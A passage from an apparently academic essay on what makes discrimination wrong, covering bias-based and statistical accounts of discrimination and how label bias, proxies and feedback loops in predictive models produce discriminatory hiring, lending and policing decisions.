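2. Many philosophers have therefore concluded that wrongful discrimination is not a distinct kind of wrong.
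3. But this follows only if the common flaw has to be a specific moral wrong.
4. It could instead be a more general mistake in how people respond to norms, namely being biased.
5. Being biased, in Kelly's sense of systematically departing from a norm, gives a unified and plausible account of what makes wrongful discrimination wrong.

For example, one employer might systematically underrate women's work, while another rates it correctly but cares less about women's interests than men's. The two employers depart from different norms, so they need not commit the same specific wrong, but both are biased against women. On this account, harm, respect and equality can all matter in different cases, and bias is what makes them all cases of discrimination.

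The account would be circular if "biased" meant systematically and unfairly discriminatory, as it does for Friedman and Nissenbaum. Munch and Steglich-Petersen avoid this by using Kelly's definition, which does not mention discrimination. But many systematic errors, such as a pupil's repeated mistake in long division, are not moral wrongs, so the account also needs to specify which norms matter. It becomes circular again if the relevant norm is "do not discriminate wrongfully". Using "give equal weight to equal interests" instead avoids the circularity, but then a norm about respect explains much of what makes discrimination wrong.

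The restaurant owner with racist customers is not mistaken about what he will earn when he hires the white waiter, so his choice is biased only if the relevant norm requires him to ignore their prejudice. It seems he should ignore it, but a theory of wrongful discrimination needs to explain why. Munch and Steglich-Petersen may have found what the cases have in common without finding what makes each of them wrong.

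An act can also be biased without being wrong overall, as in Kelly's example of the referee whose family is threatened. This is no objection if bias is a reason against an act that other reasons can outweigh, as harm is on the harm-based account.

### A screening model that nobody designed to exclude anyone

Accounts of what makes discrimination wrong grew mostly out of cases in which one person treats another badly. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen examines accounts based on harm, disrespect and social inequality. He concludes that each explains some standard cases of direct discrimination, but that they explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithmic discrimination less well. He calls the prospects of explaining all wrongful discrimination by a single factor "bleak".

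Suppose a company uses a model to choose whom to interview. The model has no information about applicants' sex, but it subtracts points for years out of work, because past employees with gaps in their careers had slightly lower reviews. Nobody who built or bought the model wanted to exclude women, or thought about whether it would. Of the 1,000 women and 1,000 men who apply, 250 women and 400 men get an interview. Nadia falls just below the cut-off, only because she spent three years out of work caring for her father.

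The harm-based account looks promising here because harm does not require a motive. Nadia has lost a chance of a job, and the model's effects are not tiny if it screens thousands of people. But whether it harms women as a group depends on the comparison. If the managers who used to read the applications would have interviewed 200 women, 50 more women get interviews under the model. If the same model without the penalty for gaps would have selected 320, the penalty means 70 fewer women get interviews. The account needs a reason to prefer one comparison, and the phrase "some suitable alternative situation" does not provide one. A man with the same gap loses just as much as Nadia, so her loss alone does not explain why the complaint is about sex. To explain that, the account would have to appeal to the wider disadvantage of women.

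Disrespect is harder to find, because the model does not weigh anyone's interests and any disrespect has to come from the people responsible for it. On Eidelson's account, failing to consider women's interests can be disrespectful even without hostility. A company that never checked who was getting interviews might be disrespectful in this way, while one that checked carefully and missed the problem would not be, though Nadia would be in the same position either way. If the company then learned of the difference and kept the penalty only because changing it was inconvenient, the case for calling it disrespectful would be much stronger, even though the model's formula had not changed.

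On Hellman's account, the company does have power over Nadia, but a deduction for years out of work doesn't clearly demean women. It may suggest that caring for relatives is not real work, or only that skills fade. Applicants who never learn about the deduction can't interpret it. Beeghly reports that Hellman explains the wrong of indirect discrimination differently, by arguing that it compounds an earlier injustice.

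Moreau's account fits the case better. The model treats an unbroken career as normal, which suits people who have somebody else to look after their relatives. If women do most of this work and have less power partly as a result, the penalty for career gaps helps keep them in a lower position. Women who know about the penalty must also consider it when deciding whether to care for a parent. One interview is probably not a basic good, but access to work may be, and Nadia could lose that access if most employers used the same model.

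Much of this depends on facts about society that nobody could find in the model. It also leaves open how far the company is at fault. Cossette-Lefebvre's *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* proposes that accounts based on social equality should consider negligence as well as structural disadvantage. Considering negligence would distinguish a company that took reasonable care from one that did not check. Dorfman and Dagan's account can also cover the case without a bad motive, since it includes decisions that *result* in holding a trait against someone.

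The bias-based account doesn't require a motive either, but whether the model counts as biased depends on the norm it is held to. If the model should predict performance reviews, it may not be biased. If it should predict how well people would do the job, and managers underrated employees who had taken time out, it is biased against people like Nadia. But if people with gaps really do perform slightly worse in their first two years, the model meets both standards. Nadia could then call it biased only by appealing to a further norm, such as that women should not be disadvantaged for looking after relatives. Munch and Steglich-Petersen's account allows for such a norm, but she would still have to defend it on grounds such as harm, respect or equality.

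## How statistical bias and discrimination come apart

Statistical bias, the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value, is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination. Nadia could object to the penalty for career gaps even if the model's predictions were right. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, observe that most of the literature assumes that a system without bias does not discriminate. That assumption is mistaken if "bias" means statistical bias.

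### Biased models that do not discriminate

Suppose a hiring model scores every applicant exactly five points too high. If the company has ten vacancies and takes the ten highest scorers, it hires the same ten people as it would have without the error. If it hires everyone above a fixed cut-off, it also hires some people whose correct scores would fall below it. This costs the company money, but no applicant is worse off because of a trait.

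A model that underestimates everyone equally can still harm one group more than another. Suppose it gives every applicant five points too few and the cut-off is 62. It then wrongly rejects anyone who deserves a score from 62 up to 67. It treats a man and a woman who deserve the same score identically, but if 40 of every 100 women and only 20 of every 100 men deserve scores in that range, it wrongly rejects women at twice the rate of men.

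Some biases have nothing to do with people. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Dignum and Bensch mention a set of pictures in which every snowmobile is in snow. A program trained on them may use the snow to recognise snowmobiles, and then have trouble with one parked indoors. Dignum and Bensch conclude that a bias in the process that produces a model may or may not make the model socially biased, and that its influence is sometimes good. For instance, if managers rate women's work half a point too low, a developer could add half a point to every woman's predicted review. The predictions would then overestimate the managers' ratings but be right on average about the quality of the work.

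Ferrer and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that is biased towards hiring young people. They think we should call it discriminatory only if the context does not justify hiring more young people than old. A theatre casting teenage characters, for example, has a good reason to prefer younger actors. Counting how many young and old people the algorithm selects is therefore not enough to tell whether it discriminates.

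The theatre example shows only that bias can occur without *wrongful* discrimination, whereas the uniform five-point overestimate shows that bias can occur without any discrimination. The theatre, like the film director who considered only black actors, does discriminate on the generic definition, though it probably does nothing wrong. Its "bias" is also a preference, which need not involve any mistake about how well people can act.

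### An employer with accurate statistics

The best-known case of discrimination without statistical bias comes from economics. In *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, Edmund Phelps (1972) modeled an employer who cannot observe applicants' ability and has to estimate it. Aigner and Cain (1977) set out the model step by step in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*.

The employer gives each applicant a test. The score *y* is the applicant's true ability *q* plus an error *u*, such as good or bad luck on the day:

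$$y = q + u$$

The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. Someone with a very high score is probably able, but has probably also been lucky. The best guess at their ability therefore lies somewhere between their score and the average for their group. Where it lies depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects ability:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

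This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts ability from scores. Such a slope is always the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one we predict from. Because luck is unrelated to ability, the covariance here is just Var(*q*), and the variance of the scores is Var(*q*) + Var(*u*). The line also passes through the group's average ability, α, since someone with an average score should get an average estimate. This gives

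$$\hat q = \alpha + \gamma(y - \alpha) = \gamma y + (1 - \gamma)\alpha$$

γ ranges from 0, when the test is worthless and the employer has only the group to go on, to 1, when the test is perfect and she can ignore the group.

Suppose ability and luck vary equally within each group in the earlier hiring example, so γ is 0.5. Triangles have an average ability of 60 and squares 50, perhaps because squares went to worse schools. Tessa, a triangle, and Sam, a square, both score 70.

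- Tessa's estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65.
- Sam's estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60.

With a cut-off of 62 for estimated ability, the employer hires Tessa and rejects Sam. A triangle needs a score of 64 to get the job, and a square needs 74. Sam would have got the job with the same score if he had been a triangle, so the employer discriminates against him on the generic definition. Yet the employer's estimates are right on average, because triangles who score 70 have an average ability of 65 and squares who score 70 have an average ability of 60.

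She could treat the two alike by using one average for everybody, which is 55 if the groups are equally large. Both estimates are then 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 55 = 62.5, and she hires both. But she now makes an error about each group:

| Applicants who score 70 | Triangles | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Average true ability | 65 | 60 |
| Estimate with each group's own average | 65 | 60 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate with the shared average | 62.5 | 62.5 |
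| Error | −2.5 | +2.5 |

The two errors cancel across all applicants, so she would find the bias only by checking each group separately. In this example, she has to choose between treating equal scores equally and having no bias within either group.

A predictive model can reproduce her reasoning even if no one intends it to. If a company's past records are accurate and include each person's group, linear regression gives a rule close to "30 + 0.5 × score, minus 5 for squares", which is Phelps's formula. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues more generally that machine learning performs statistical discrimination by default. If so, correcting developers' biased choices will not by itself stop models from disadvantaging some groups.

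### Two ways of averaging the errors

Whether the employer's estimates are unbiased depends on whose errors we average. Her errors average zero among people with the same *score*, but not among people with the same *ability*.

If a triangle and a square both have a true ability of 70, each scores 70 on average over many tests, because their luck averages out. The employer's estimates average 65 for the triangle and 60 for the square, so she underrates both, but the square by twice as much. Aigner and Cain point out that, at every level of ability, members of the group with the lower average will get less than equally able members of the other group. They call this an "apparent paradox" and attribute it to the employer's imperfect information.

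The analyst who moved every estimate halfway towards the average at similar firms also accepted some bias in return for smaller errors. If Phelps's employer used raw scores instead of her formula, her estimates would be right on average for people of any given ability, but her average squared error would double, from 50 to 100 if ability and luck each have a variance of 100.

The employer has a reason to average over people with the same score, because she can see their scores but not their ability. Sam has a reason to average over people who are as able as he is. If he is able, he can correctly say that her method systematically underrates people like him, and she can correctly say that it has no bias. The case therefore shows discrimination without bias only in the sense of "bias" that she, or a developer checking a model's predictions against results, would normally use.

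### Whether equal scores deserve equal pay

Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's employer discriminates in the economic sense, which they define as unequal pay for equal productivity. They test for this between groups by checking whether average pay is proportional to average productivity, and in Phelps's model each group earns, on average, what it produces. They add that paying triangles and squares equally for equal scores would discriminate against triangles, who are more productive on average at each score. But they accept that discrimination in schooling may have caused the difference in ability, and that the law need not adopt an economist's definition.

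Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the US Supreme Court has "emphatically and repeatedly" rejected generalisations about groups as a justification for otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals, but that such practices are pervasive anyway. Many health care fields use diagnostic algorithms that consider race and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. These patients are in Sam's position, with symptoms in place of a test score.

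The economic definition compares the averages of two groups, while the generic one compares how Sam fared with how Sam would have fared as a triangle. Both calculations are correct, but the economic definition has an odd consequence for individuals. Under it, a group's pay can be fair on average even when every able member earns less than an equally able outsider.

### When only the quality of the test differs

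Aigner and Cain also consider groups with the same average ability and a test that measures one group less well. They cite research from the time that found the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American university admissions, predicted black students' grades less reliably than white students'.

Suppose both groups average 60, but γ is 0.8 for triangles and 0.4 for squares. A score of 80 gives a triangle an estimate of 76 and a square an estimate of 68. A score of 40 gives a triangle 44 and a square 52. If the employer hires everyone and pays them by their estimates, squares earn less than triangles with the same score when that score is above 60 and more when it is below, but the groups earn the same on average.

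If she hires only people with estimates of at least 70, low-scoring squares lose their advantage, because nobody with a low score gets a job. A triangle now needs a score of 72.5 and a square needs 85. Aigner and Cain illustrate the most extreme version with a test that is perfect for white workers and worthless for black workers. An employer who wants only workers of above-average ability then hires half of the white workers and none of the black workers, even though the groups are equally able and she has no preference between them.

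An employer who dislikes risk might also prefer people whose ability she can estimate more precisely. Aigner and Cain think this could lead to lower pay for a group whose ability is harder to estimate, even if its average ability is equal, though they doubt that it explains gaps as large as 10 to 30 per cent. Dignum and Bensch describe something similar in lending, where a program may classify an application as "approve" but reject it because the probability of that classification is too low. This can disadvantage groups with few people in the data, because predictions about them are usually less certain.

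### Dislike, true beliefs and false beliefs

The employer in Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) dislikes dealing with members of a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*, and they call what Phelps's employer does *statistical discrimination*. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019) that economists have neglected employers who rely on false statistics.

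Sometimes an observer cannot distinguish these employers by whom they hire. Suppose γ is 0.5 and each employer requires an estimate of 62 from triangles, whose average is 60.

- Becker's employer knows that squares also average 60, but dislikes them and requires an estimate of 67 from them.
- The accurate employer lives in a town where squares really do average 50. She requires 62 from everyone.
- The mistaken employer also requires 62 from everyone, but believes that squares average 50 when they average 60.

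All three employers hire triangles who score at least 64 and squares who score at least 74. Only the mistaken employer is statistically biased, because she underrates every square by five points. The other two make unbiased estimates but also reject Sam.

How to change an employer's behavior depends on the reason for it. Correct figures would help the mistaken employer but wouldn't remove the other employer's dislike. The accurate employer already knows the figures, and might change only if she had a better test or if squares had better schools.

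Aigner and Cain thought it implausible that false beliefs could explain much discrimination, because a company that underrates squares will miss good workers, and competitors with better information should drive it out of business. Bohren and colleagues reply that people often get little feedback on their decisions. An employer who rarely hires squares has few chances to discover that she is wrong about them. She may also be right about squares in general but not know that the ones who apply to her are unusually able. According to the version of their paper published in 2025, fewer than 7% of empirical papers on discrimination in economics consider inaccurate beliefs.

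### An experiment on pay for maths questions

Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 589 people from the United States and India to act as workers, each of whom answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which gave their age, sex, country and details such as their favourite colour. The employer then stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, and earned one cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired. Afterwards, the researchers asked employers how well they thought each group had done.

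| Average gap | Men over women | Indians over Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offers (cents) | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| Correct answers | 3.32 | −0.65 |
| Correct answers employers expected | 1.89 | 2.72 |

False beliefs can account for the whole gap in offers. The employers offered Indians more although Americans did slightly better, but they had expected Indians to do much better. If anything, they offered Indians a little less than their beliefs implied. Economists have often looked only at the first two rows, which on their own suggest a taste for hiring Indians.

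The gap in wages between men and women was much smaller than the gap in correct answers, so someone using the usual method would infer prejudice against men. But employers underestimated how much better men had done, which explains most of that apparent prejudice. Bohren and colleagues add that the rest may not be hostility to men, since some employers may have thought it fair to pay people similar amounts.

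The researchers next told the employers each group's true average and showed them ten more profiles. The gap in favour of Indians halved, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents, while the gap in favour of men grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents. Accurate information reduced one kind of discrimination but seems to have increased the other, because employers had underestimated men's real advantage on this test. The evidence for the increase is weaker, though it becomes clearer when the analysis also accounts for the workers' other characteristics.

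The experiment probably gave employers little opportunity to act on dislike, since they saw only written descriptions and knew that researchers were watching. The researchers also didn't ask about beliefs again after giving employers the true figures, so we can't tell whether the remaining gap in favour of Indians came from preference or from employers not fully accepting the figures. Outside an experiment, the "true" averages may be unreliable. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to understate a driver's speed in their records when the driver is white than when the driver belongs to a minority.

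### Judging people as individuals

Sam might say that the average for squares is beside the point. He took the test himself, and the employer marked him down for how other people do. His argument would go like this:

1. People have a claim to be treated as individuals.
2. Someone who judges a person by the average of their group does not treat them as an individual.
3. The employer lowered her estimate of Sam because of the average for squares.
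4. So she wronged him, even though her figures were correct.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) discusses a 1965 protest over Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia. Dewey's had told its staff not to serve a crowd of rowdy young gay customers, and the staff turned away anyone who looked queer. A gay rights group handed out leaflets saying that it cared about "the worth of an individual" and how that person behaved. The group wanted staff to throw out people who misbehaved, whoever they were. Beeghly notes that this complaint would stand even if gay customers had been rowdier on average.

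The usual reply is that all prediction generalises. A score of 70 is evidence about Sam only because of how *other people* with that score have turned out. Aigner and Cain make this point against an economist who had contrasted the average characteristics of a person's group with the person's "own" characteristics. They ask whether a test score is really the person's own, or whether it also refers to a group, the people who got that score. If premise 2 were right, the employer would fail to treat Sam as an individual even if she used only his score.

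Beeghly shows how implausible the result would be with the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket. The girl sees someone in a uniform, assumes that this person works there and expects help. She has judged a stranger by apparent group membership, but it is hard to believe that she has done anything wrong. So anyone who wants to keep the argument has to say more precisely what treating someone as an individual involves.

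Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Beeghly quotes, proposes that we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. This excuses the girl but doesn't help Sam, because his group's average is relevant and available. The employer who uses it therefore treats him as an individual, while the one who applies the shared average of 55 to everybody does not. Eidelson objects that the proposal turns a complaint about how we relate to a particular person into a general demand to be careful with evidence.

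Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that we may generalise about people, but argues that treating them as individuals requires respecting their autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves how to live. In a later statement that Beeghly quotes, he says we must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how someone has used their autonomy to shape their life, and must not predict their choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose.

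Beeghly illustrates the second requirement with a party guest who expects a woman to pick up a baby. He treats her as having no say in the matter if he thinks biology compels women to love babies, but not if he thinks only that women often love them.

For Sam, much depends on what "reasonable weight" means. His score partly reflects how hard he chose to work, and the employer gives it a weight of 0.5. That weight makes her estimates most accurate, so it is hard to call unreasonable on the evidence she has. It would be different if she had samples of Sam's work and didn't read them because the group average was easier to use. Similarly, a bank considers what customers have done when it looks at their repayment records, but mostly doesn't when it looks only at their postcodes.

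Munch and Knudsen discuss a clearer violation in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Parker, who runs admissions at a college, glances at Muhammad's application and discards it because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. On Eidelson's account, Parker ignores that it is up to Muhammad whether he commits a crime.

Munch and Knudsen agree that Parker wrongs Muhammad but doubt that autonomy explains why this is a failure to treat him as an individual. Locking someone up without good reason also violates their autonomy, yet the prisoner would not naturally complain of not being treated as an individual. Munch and Knudsen prefer the view that treating people as individuals requires paying attention to them as agents, by looking for evidence of their own beliefs, desires and intentions. People sometimes act together as a group, and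 then it can be a mistake to ignore the group.

On these accounts, Parker is more clearly at fault than Phelps's employer. Parker lets the group average replace what he could have learned about Muhammad, whereas the employer adds it to what she knows about Sam. If she wrongs Sam, that is probably better explained by something other than how she reasoned, such as the harm to people who are already badly off or the way her rule helps keep squares in a lower position.

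### Whether a well-supported belief can wrong someone

In every case so far, the employer has done something to Sam, but some philosophers think she could wrong him just by what she believes. Beeghly describes a man on a bus who passes the protest at Dewey's and silently thinks of the protesters as "degenerate pedophiles". He grew up in a sect that kept other information from him. Beeghly holds that he wrongs the protesters even though his belief may fit all the evidence he has ever had.

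His belief is false, but cases in which the statistics are true are harder. The philosopher Rima Basu discusses someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that the diner will tip badly. She argues that even if statistics support this belief, it can still wrong the diner, because moral norms as well as evidence govern what we ought to believe about each other. She points out that in a society shaped by racism, the evidence may well favour racist beliefs.

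One objection is that we don't control our beliefs as we control our actions, so we can't owe it to anyone not to hold them. Basu rejects the assumption that moral obligations require that kind of control. Another objection is that the wrong is a related act or omission, such as serving the diner badly or never questioning the stereotype, rather than the belief. This explains many real cases, but it implies that the diner's complaint about the belief itself is confused.

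A different response is that such beliefs go beyond the evidence. The philosopher Jessie Munton argues this about some statistical beliefs in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*. Suppose most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile, and a friend asks you whether to have hers spayed. It would be silly to tell her not to bother because Dalmatians are infertile anyway. They are infertile only *because* their owners have them spayed. The statistic is accurate, but it isn't *projectable*, meaning that we can't reliably extend it to a new case.

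If squares average 50 because most of them went to bad schools, extending that average to a square from a good school is the same kind of mistake. So we don't need a special moral rule for beliefs to explain how an accurate statistic can lead to an unjustified belief about a person. But if Sam went to a typical school for squares, the average does extend to him, and he has no complaint based on Munton's point.

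Even then, if ability and luck are normally distributed, as Aigner and Cain assume, estimates of 65 for Tessa and 60 for Sam leave about a 31% chance that Sam is abler. An employer who believes that Sam is less able has ignored that chance, and a critic of Basu can say that this belief was never well supported. An employer who believes only that Sam is *probably* less able has not made that mistake. Basu's view is more controversial when applied to this second employer, because it would imply that her belief wrongs Sam even though it is true and exactly as strong as the evidence warrants.

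If the employer suspended judgement about whether Sam is less able than Tessa, she might spare him an insulting belief, but she would still have to hire him or turn him away. The estimate for him is 60 and the cut-off is 62, so she would turn him away either way.

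## How a bias in data becomes a discriminatory decision

Sam lost the job even though the employer had accurate figures and used them correctly. Companies that use predictive models often have worse data than that employer did. A fault can enter when someone collects the past cases, chooses the label or the features, or uses the model, and the right remedy depends on the step at which it entered.

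### Where bias gets in

Data can be accurate and still record the results of an injustice. Dignum and Bensch explain that this *historical bias* can arise even when the measurements and the sample are perfect. Berendt's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2020) gives an example from long before machine learning. From the 1930s, American surveyors marked some neighbourhoods in red on city maps as risky places to invest in property. Most of the red areas were black neighbourhoods, and people who lived there paid more for loans or could not get them. Suppose their grandchildren therefore have less money to fall back on and miss more repayments. A model trained on accurate repayment records will give the grandchildren lower scores, and the bank will have no errors in its records to correct.

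The past cases can also differ from the people the model will score. Dignum and Bensch mention a passport system in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man because it classified his eyes as closed, perhaps because its developers had trained it on too few pictures of Asian men. They also describe Street Bump, an app that uses a phone's motion sensor to detect road problems. Parts of the city where few people own smartphones send in few reports, so a city that relied on the app would tend to repair roads elsewhere first.

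Leaving a group out of the sample does not always harm that group. If a test predicts job performance equally well for men and women, a rule derived only from men's records will work for women too. The passport system presumably failed because its rule for telling open eyes from closed ones did not work on faces unlike those it was trained on.

An error in the label is harder to escape, because the trainer fits the whole rule to the label. In an extreme case, the label consists of somebody's earlier decisions. In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program for the first screening of applicants, with rules based on data about previous admissions. Lowry and Macpherson reported in 1988, and Berendt recounts, that the program systematically discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The school presumably wanted to find good future doctors,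 but the program picked people whom the earlier selectors would have chosen, and making it more accurate would only have made it match their choices more closely.

A feature can be less informative about one group than another, like the admissions test that Aigner and Cain discussed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin. A model that uses these readings therefore has less accurate data about some patients than about others.

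*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model for predicting strokes whose useful predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these has much to do with strokes, but people who often see doctors have more of them on record. If someone rarely sees a doctor, the lack of such entries reveals very little about their health.

A model that works well where its developers tested it can fail elsewhere. *Toward equitable digital health* warns that a model trained mainly on data from large specialist hospitals in cities may perform poorly for patients in rural areas or at a family doctor's practice. For example, chest pain is more alarming in a patient at a specialist hospital, where another doctor has often already suspected something serious, than in someone who has just walked into a village surgery. If most members of a minority live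 in the countryside, the resulting errors will affect them disproportionately, even though the original data contained no mistakes.

### Decisions that shape the next data

A model's predictions can also affect the data later used to retrain it. Dignum and Bensch give the example of a system that predicts crime in different parts of a city. Police make more arrests where more officers are present, so the arrest figures for a heavily policed district are too high compared with those for other districts. If the city then uses the predictions to decide where to send officers, it can send even more of them to that district, and the resulting arrests can bias the retrained model further.

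The gap can stay the same or grow, depending on how the city uses the predictions. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. The city has ten patrols, and each records ten offences wherever it goes. For historical reasons, six patrols work in the north and four in the south, so the police record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south.

If the city assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it again sends six to the north and four to the south, and the gap stays the same every month. If it sends eight patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, recorded offences rise to 80 in the north and fall to 20 in the south. Actual crime is equal in the two districts throughout. The city could discover this by sending five patrols to each district for a month, but not by collecting more data in the same way.

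In that example, the loop makes the records misleading. A loop can also make a false prediction come true. A 2020 essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a single parent who hopes to go to law school. With a scholarship, the parent could work fewer hours, study more and get better grades. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that single parents will make poor use of scholarships, so they get none. Their grades then suffer, and a law school that trains its own model on those grades will find that single parents really do worse. The grades are accurate, but they reflect an injustice that the first model's bias caused.

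### A test, a postcode and a biased label

The harm a biased label does depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a company has records on equal numbers of past employees from two groups, A and B, and half of each group was able. Supervisors rated 90% of the able employees in group A as good, but only 60% of those in group B. They also rated 10% of the employees who were not able as good in each group. The company uses these ratings as its label.

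It now has 1,000 applicants from each group, and again half of each group are able. Every applicant takes a test that reveals exactly who is able. The model isn't given the applicant's group, but As and Bs live in different places, so the applicant's postcode reveals it. An applicant's score is the share of past employees with the same test result and from the same postcodes who got a good rating.

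| Applicants | Score with the postcode | Cut-off of 0.7 | Cut-off of 0.5 | Score without the postcode | Cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 able As | 0.9 | hired | hired | 0.75 | hired |
| 500 able Bs | 0.6 | rejected | hired | 0.75 | hired |
| 500 other As | 0.1 | rejected | rejected | 0.1 | rejected |
| 500 other Bs | 0.1 | rejected | rejected | 0.1 | rejected |

When the model uses the postcode and the cut-off is 0.7, the company hires all 500 able As and none of the able Bs. Yet the model's predictions of its label are correct on average. If the company hired the able Bs and the same supervisors rated them, 60% would get a good rating, as the model predicts. A developer who compared scores with ratings would find nothing wrong. The model is biased only as a measure of ability, because it gives Bs lower scores than equally able As.

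The supervisors' bias keeps able Bs from being hired only if the model also uses a proxy for group, here the postcode, and the cut-off falls between the scores of able As and able Bs. If the company lowers the cut-off to 0.5, it hires the able people in both groups, although the Bs still score lower. If it keeps the cut-off at 0.7 but drops the postcode, the trainer can no longer separate able As from able Bs, so both get the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75, and pass.

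The company might choose such a cut-off simply because it has few vacancies. With 1,000 vacancies, it can take everyone who scores at least 0.6, but with only 500, it will take the 500 highest scorers, all of whom are As. Without the postcode, 1,000 applicants would be tied for those 500 jobs, and choosing among them at random would give Bs about half of the places.

An able B would have got the job with an A's postcode, but this doesn't settle whether using the postcode is direct discrimination. The company may also never discover its mistake, because once it stops hiring Bs, it gets no new evidence about how well they work.

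### Why an accurate model can be worse at finding able people

Companies usually keep a feature because it improves the predictions, and the postcode does improve them. If a good rating counts as 1 and any other rating as 0, the average squared difference between score and rating among able applicants is 0.165 with the postcode and 0.1875 without it. A company that judged its model by the ratings would therefore keep the postcode.

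If we compare the scores with ability instead, counting each able applicant as 1, the result reverses. With the postcode, the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 miss by 0.1 and 0.4, so the average squared error is 0.085. Without it, both scores are 0.75 and miss by 0.25, so the average is 0.0625. Using the postcode therefore makes the model better at predicting ratings but worse at predicting ability.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a more general version of this. Suppose a developer trains a model on a substitute for the true outcome. If, among people who are alike in their other features, a feature tends to go up with the substitute but down with the true outcome, dropping it reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. For models that add a fixed amount per unit of the feature, they prove a simple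 form of the result that also covers a feature with no link to the true outcome once the others are known. The postcode is such a feature, because the test already shows who is able.

The main example concerns arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Because police there catch a larger share of offenders, that person has probably committed fewer offences. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again. But if they do, police are more likely to arrest them. A model trained on arrests may therefore give them a higher risk score than the other person, when it should give them a lower one.

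Adding features still generally helps when a label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features. Developers usually can't check whether the condition holds, since they would need to know the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the result with 25,918 felony arrest cases from one American county, but they had to simulate who would actually reoffend. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, while including it helped when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

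### When removing the proxy does not help

Removing the postcode worked in the hiring example because of several convenient assumptions. One is that the cut-off was below 0.75. If the company required 0.8, then without the postcode it would hire nobody, so the able As would lose 500 jobs and the able Bs would gain none.

The postcode was also the only feature that revealed an applicant's group. If applicants also listed their school, and As and Bs went to different schools, the trainer could give the school the weight it had given the postcode. Sometimes the user can hardly do without the suspect feature. In their essay, Kusner and Loftus cite previous offences in a model for parole decisions, since the number on record can reflect racial bias in past policing. They conclude that researchers may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

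Removing a proxy also makes no difference when the records accurately describe an unequal situation. Suppose that Bs went to worse schools, so only 300 of the 1,000 Bs are able, and that the supervisors rate everyone correctly. The company hires the same 500 As and 300 Bs whether or not the model uses the postcode, because the test already measures everything the ratings depend on. It could hire more Bs by lowering its cut-off for them or by training them.

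Removing the proxy can make things worse for Bs if the errors are in a feature. Suppose again that half of each group are able, but that the label is now correct and the test has the errors that the supervisors made before. It passes 90% of able As, 60% of able Bs and 10% of everyone else. Of the 650 Bs who fail, 200 are able, so with the postcode they score 200/650, or about 0.31. Of the 500 As who fail, 50 are able, so they score 0.1. Without the postcode, everyone who fails scores 250/1,150, or about 0.22, so the score of Bs who fail drops.

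If the company hires people who score above 0.5, it hires those who pass the test, whether or not the model uses the postcode. But if it invites everyone above 0.3 to a second interview, Bs who failed the test are invited only if the model uses the postcode. With the postcode, the model can account for a fail being weaker evidence about a B. Using the postcode helps here because the errors come from the test, although it was harmful when the supervisors made them.

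### Experiments that put bias into data

Real data sets rarely come with a record of how biased they are. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, therefore added known amounts of bias themselves. They used seven data sets that are popular in fairness research, including records of income, employment and reoffending, and two collections of medical images. In the training data, they deleted members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested each model on data they had not altered.

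The main measure was how much more often the model recognised a favourable case in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. A favourable case is one with an outcome that tends to bring the person a benefit, such as a high income or, for the medical images, an illness that needs attention. The table gives this gap in percentage points for four of the comparisons.

| Data set and trait | Original data | Group absent from training | 20% of its favourable labels reversed | All reversed |
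|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

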